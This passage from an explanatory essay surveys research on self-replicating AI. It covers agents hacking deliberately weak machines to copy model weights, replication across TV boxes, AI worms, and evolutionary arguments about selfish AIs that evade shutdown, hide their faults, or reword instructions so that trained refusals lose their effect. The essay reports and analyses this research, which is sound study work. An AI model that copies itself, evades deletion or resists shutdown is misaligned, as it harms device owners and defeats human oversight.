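Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, managed this in 2 of 36 attempts (6%). Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, managed it in 29 of 36 (81%), excluding four attempts it refused. With so few attempts, the later model's true rate could be from about 65% to 90%, but the rise is too big to be chance. OpenAI's models went from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4.

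The older Claude model gained full control of the target machine every time, but then mostly failed while moving the weights and starting them up. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from better handling of a large copy rather than from hacking.

None of these agents copied itself, because the Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights. Instead, they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which anyone can download. Qwen models could copy themselves, though less reliably, and the best succeeded in 33% of attempts. In one run, it started in Canada with a single instruction and spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each copy launching the next.

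To keep spreading, a copy has to produce more than one successor on average. At an 81% success rate, that takes two attempts. The larger Qwen model's success rate fell from 19% at the first step of a chain to 9% at the second and 6% at the third. At 6%, a copy would need about 17 attempts. That rate excludes the 327 of 421 runs at the third step in which the model refused the task. If refusals count as failures, a copy would need about 70 attempts.

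The targets were also easy. Each had one deliberate weakness and none of the usual defences, and the researchers told the agents which machine to attack. The cybersecurity specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*.

Palisade also built a public simulator, described in The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. It uses the measured success rates and copying times, and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. In the simulation, Opus produces 13,000 copies within 12 hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. Palisade calls this an upper limit. A real copy needs a machine with a powerful graphics processor, and Air and colleagues think finding enough vulnerable ones is probably the main obstacle.

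The experiments measured whether agents could copy a model when told to, so they don't show how often an agent would try unprompted. Some models have tried to copy their weights elsewhere when researchers told them they would be replaced or retrained. But Air and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests, even as success on its self-replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

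### Television boxes

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a report on whether AI models could spread across cheap household devices. Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* that GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion weights, installed a working model on all eight machines of a simplified test network in four of five trials, and on seven in the other. The model it installed was far smaller, because GLM-5.2's own weights take up over a terabyte and didn't fit.

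No other downloadable model in the tests completed the sequence without help from GLM-5.2, but small models could do parts of it. One with 9 billion weights got a model running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. Another, with 26 billion, ran across 15 Android television boxes and produced about 18 words a minute. Anthropic estimates that the 26-billion-weight model would need 71 to 150 hours to set itself up on a new machine at that speed, and that the 9-billion-weight model would need 28 to 51 hours.

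The models that could do the whole job were too big for the cheap machines. Anthropic expects that gap to narrow. It projects that if small models keep improving at their past rate, one with about 30 billion weights could be capable enough by the end of 2026. The projection uses a general index of AI ability, so it doesn't show that such a model would copy itself quickly. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that Anthropic expects early replicators to take roughly a day to double, but all the set-up times measured on the boxes were too long to allow this.

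Outsiders were divided. The Indian Express' *AI could 'self-replicate' and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* reports that some experts accused the company of "vendor exaggeration" and argued that models are too big to move around efficiently. Anthropic answers the second point by saying that slow replicators would be an early sign of faster ones. In *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat less novel than it seems.

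*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm driven by small models that fit on a single graphics processor. It spread by itself through a test network for seven days. The researchers concluded that such models already make good enough decisions to be a severe risk. They can lack exact technical knowledge, however, so a model may correctly identify a weakness and still fail to exploit it. This is consistent with Anthropic's results, since a machine with a large graphics processor has far more memory than a television box.

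### A copy 300 million times the size

The Slammer worm was 376 bytes. The Qwen model that Palisade's agents copied is about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times as large. At 100 megabits a second, Slammer takes about 30 millionths of a second to send, while the Qwen model takes over two and a half hours.

Palisade's agents had faster connections and needed 30 to 60 minutes for each replication, about as long as the Code Red worm of 2001 took to double. A model-sized replicator could therefore in principle spread as fast as some ordinary worms have. It would be much slower than Slammer, which would have made 13,000 copies in about two minutes.

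Those 13,000 copies of Slammer would take up 5 megabytes, while as many copies of the Qwen model would take up about 1.5 million gigabytes. O'Reilly compared sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine to walking through a china shop while swinging a ball and chain. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine wherever people run AI models, and they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. That median is probably a poor guide to this case, because most intruders try to stay quiet, and something that doubled every hour and moved 119 gigabytes for each copy would be very hard to miss. Small size doesn't guarantee secrecy either, since Slammer's constant scanning clogged the internet.

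Tom's Hardware calculated that infecting two million devices would take around 6,300 years of work, even at 28 hours each. The computing power gained would be roughly that of 40 high-end graphics processors. But new copies can share the work. If each device could run a whole model and every copy helped, infecting two million would take 21 doublings, or less than a month. If 15 devices had to share one 26-billion-parameter model, as in the test, the model would have to capture 15 more before a second copy could run. At 71 hours per device, each doubling would take 44 days, and infecting two million devices would take about two years.

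An agent could avoid most of this delay by working out once how to get into one kind of device, then writing an ordinary program that does the same thing and spreads in seconds. Tom's Hardware describes a similar hybrid, in which ordinary code does the routine work and a model handles anything unexpected. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario divides the work in the same way. A hybrid could also correct a mistake like the one that made Slammer skip parts of the internet.

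### Copying the personality and renting the mind

Some AI agents don't need to copy any weights to reproduce. An agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source program, consists of a few text files that describe its character, instructions and memories. To think, it sends requests to a large model that a company runs. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that such an agent could reproduce by copying only the text files. A 100-kilobyte copy would be more than a million times smaller than the Qwen model.

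The text files can be short because someone else supplies the rest, as with the RNA in the test tube and the rabies virus. Unlike those two, a personality self-replicator can plan, because it can use a mind as capable as the best on the market. It doesn't have to build that mind, so the earlier argument that a mind in every copy slows copying doesn't apply.

An agent that rents its model has to keep paying for it. Suppose the agent earns $15 a day, legally or not, and spends $10 on the model. If setting up a new copy costs $50, each copy can produce another every ten days. If its income falls below $10 a day, or the company renting out the model closes its account, it stops. The company can therefore stop such agents by closing their accounts, an option nobody had against Slammer, if it can tell them apart from its other customers. Stolen accounts and good models that anyone can run would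 make this harder. *Personality self-replicators* considers an existential threat unlikely, but expects the agents to cause harm like that from computer viruses and to be similarly hard to shut down.

A personality may also be able to move to a different model. *Persona self-replication experiment* describes a persona that directed its own copying onto GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with help from a more capable AI and a service for retraining models. It also copied itself onto Llama-70B, which has a different architecture, but that copy was somewhat less faithful. The persona's own list of what to preserve worked better than the one the researchers had helped make. If a persona changes a little with each move, natural selection could act on the differences between copies.

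### Why selection might favour selfish AIs

Natural selection needs individuals that differ, offspring that resemble their parents, and differences that affect how many offspring individuals have. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI development will meet these conditions because there will be many AI systems, developers base new ones on old ones, and successful ones spread further. The systems don't have to copy themselves, because companies spread them by buying and imitating them.

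Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if it spreads its own kind at the expense of others, whether or not it has selfish feelings. He expects competition to favour such AIs. A company that lets AI systems make decisions without waiting for human approval can act faster than a cautious rival, so the rival has to follow or lose business. AI systems that gain influence, avoid being switched off or hide their faults are more likely to remain in use.

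Natural selection also produced humans, who cooperate a great deal, but Hendrycks doubts that the reasons for this would protect people from AIs. Animals often help relatives, which share their genes, but AIs will be more like each other than like humans. People also help those who can return the favour, and humans may have little to offer an AI that does everything better. He suggests designing AIs' motives carefully, limiting what they can do and building institutions that reward cooperation.

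Like Gómez-Emilsson's pure replicators, his winners are highly capable agents that increasingly behave like simple replicators.

### Domestic and feral

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich disagree with Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI development could meet the minimal definition of natural selection, but think we can't infer much from that about which traits will spread.

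Boudry and Friederich use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. A process is more Darwinian if, for example, offspring closely resemble their parents, small changes in design make small differences to success, and success depends on an individual's own traits and not on luck. Bacteria in a flask score high on all of these. Boudry and Friederich add that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it. AI developers make large, deliberate changes, then decide which versions to keep.

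Selection among AI agents has been compared to domestication. Farmers chose which animals bred, and over many generations the animals became calmer and more obedient than their wild ancestors. Companies and customers may likewise prefer AIs that do as they are told. Even a highly competitive market could then favour docile AIs, because selfish ones wouldn't sell.

Selective breeding can change animal behavior quickly. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes and let only the tamest reproduce. His colleague Lyudmila Trut reported in 1999 that 18% of pups in the tenth generation and 35% in the twentieth eagerly sought human contact. The foxes had a head start, since their ancestors had already spent decades on fur farms.

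Breeders get the traits they select for, which aren't always gentle. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army may want an aggressive AI. Breeders can also select only on what they notice. If customers can't tell an honest AI from one that hides its mistakes well, they will favour whichever looks better. Hendrycks's worry about deception therefore still applies if AI development resembles domestication, but it becomes a worry about how well people can inspect the AIs they are selecting.

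Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they went "feral", reproducing by themselves and competing without human supervision. Domestic animals have gone feral before. Dingoes, for example, descend from domestic dogs and have lived wild in Australia for more than 3,000 years. A 2026 paper on evolvable AI in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, similarly distinguishes a *breeder* scenario, in which people choose which systems reproduce, from an *ecosystem* scenario, in which the systems reproduce and compete without anyone choosing.

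Most real cases would lie somewhere between the two. Suppose that a selfish variety of AI leaves a share $a$ more copies per generation than an obedient one, but people find and delete a share $d$ of the selfish copies each time. The selfish variety loses ground if

$$(1+a)(1-d) < 1$$

To make a faster-copying variant of an agent lose ground to the others, people have to delete just over 9% of its copies per generation if it copies itself 10% faster, and more than half if it copies itself twice as fast. A company that runs every copy on its own servers can delete all of them, so it has a breeder's full control over which ones reproduce, but nobody has that control over copies on millions of strangers' television boxes.

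Deletion also favours copies that are harder to find, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. If a variety has a 10% advantage over the obedient one but people delete 20% of its copies each generation, it shrinks by 12% per generation relative to the obedient one. A new version with the same advantage that people find only 5% of the time would grow by 4.5%.

### When copies are exact

Selection can't act on copies that are all the same. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Yudkowsky used this point against the idea that anything which replicates must evolve. He relied on an equation from the population geneticist George Price. If offspring are exactly like their parents, the average value of a trait $z$ changes in each generation by

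$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here $w$ is the number of offspring an individual leaves, $\bar{w}$ is the average of $w$, and the covariance measures how much $w$ and $z$ vary together. Suppose half of a population ignores requests to shut down and leaves three copies each, while the other half obeys and leaves one each. The covariance is 0.5 and $\bar{w}$ is 2, so the share that ignores requests rises by 0.25, from a half to three-quarters. If no agent ignores requests, the covariance is zero and the share stays at zero, however fast the population grows.

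Unlike living things, digital agents can almost entirely avoid copying errors. A 256-bit checksum, of a kind in everyday use, would miss a random error in only about one in $10^{77}$ faulty copies. If every copy of an agent checks itself this way, random mutation effectively stops. Krueger's goo could consume the planet without evolving if its designer took this precaution.

Fast growth also leaves little time for selection to act. A single replicator that doubles each generation reaches two million copies in 21 generations. If a variant leaves 10% more copies per generation, its share grows only about sevenfold in that time. Selection has much more effect once the population stops growing. If a new generation then replaces the old one every day, a variant with the same advantage goes from one in a million to half the population in 145 days.

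Agents can also change without copying errors. In Anthropic's tests, according to Digital Trends, copies of a 9-billion-parameter model wrote notes for their successors, and the success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation while the weights stayed the same. This is the Lamarckian inheritance that Thomsen and Rasmussen simulated. The improvement came from learning rather than selection, because the notes did not compete with each other. But different lineages would write different notes, and the lineages with more useful notes would spread faster. *Adaptive agentic worms are here* suggests that a swarm of agents could evolve in this way by trying many prompts and tools, much as human culture has changed far faster than human brains.

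Palisade's results suggest that such selection might act early on the wording of an agent's instructions. In the run that crossed three continents, each copy passed its original instructions to the next. Air and colleagues also found that a model's tendency to refuse depended partly on how they worded the task. Suppose that copies sometimes reword their instructions, and that one wording leads to refusal 78% of the time, as in the third step of the chain, while another never does. If the two are otherwise equal, the second leaves about 4.5 times as many copies per generation. Starting from one in a thousand, it would be in the majority after five generations. The weights would still contain the tendency to refuse that developers had trained into the model, but it would have almost no effect.

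An agent that wants to keep its goal could stop its copies from changing their instructions or leaving notes. This would prevent drift, but it would also prevent learning, and a rival that allowed both might adapt to new defences sooner. The agent could instead check each note for changes to the goal, but a checksum can't detect those. Yudkowsky's point therefore applies fully to a replicator that never has to learn, and much less to an intelligent one that keeps meeting new conditions.

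### Whether selection would keep the intelligence

If self-copying AIs competed without supervision, the most intelligent wouldn't necessarily win. *A Biologist's Guide to Self-Replicating AI*, a blog post by a theoretical biologist, applies Tilman's rule that the competitor able to live on the least of a scarce resource wins. It treats customers as that resource and forecasts that models will become smaller and more specialised, because such models need less computing power to do a particular job.

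For feral AIs, the resource would be vulnerable machines, and the rule can favor either a small model or a more capable one. A small model can run on a cheap device that a large one can't use, as in Anthropic's tests. A more capable model may be able to break into machines that a small one can't, so it has more machines to run on when easy targets are rare.

Which effect is larger depends on how quickly people repair the weaknesses that agents exploit. If millions of devices stay unprotected for years, agents that already know how to infect them gain nothing from being able to work it out again. A lineage that dropped its model and kept only the program that infects devices would copy itself in seconds and soon outnumber the others, just as the RNA that dropped its unused genes did. If people repair each weakness within days, that lineage would die out with the weakness it depends on, and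 lineages that can find new ones would survive. Good defences would therefore favour more intelligent replicators, although there would be fewer of them.

### Ending the competition

A singleton could end selection altogether, because it would have no rivals and would decide how many copies of each kind of agent to make. Bostrom's term covers a single AI, a world government, or any other arrangement that can prevent threats to its own position.

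A part of a singleton that began to copy itself for its own sake would restart natural selection from inside, as cancer does in a body. If the singleton ran as software, it could copy its parts exactly, check every copy against a master version and delete any that differed, which a body can't do with its trillions of cells. To learn, the singleton would have to allow some changes, and it would then need a reliable way to judge them.

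In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He thinks people can't assume they will avoid one. Every government might prefer a world without feral AI and still build more independent systems because it expects its rivals to.

If 20 countries agree to keep self-copying agents under control, and each has a 99% chance of keeping to the agreement in any given year, the chance that they all keep to it is 82% over one year and 13% over ten. These figures may understate how well an agreement would work, because the other countries might be able to clean up after a single failure. An escaped agent that doubled once a day would reach two million machines in three weeks, which might be long enough to organise a response. At the rate in Palisade's simulator, it would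 reach that number in about 18 hours.
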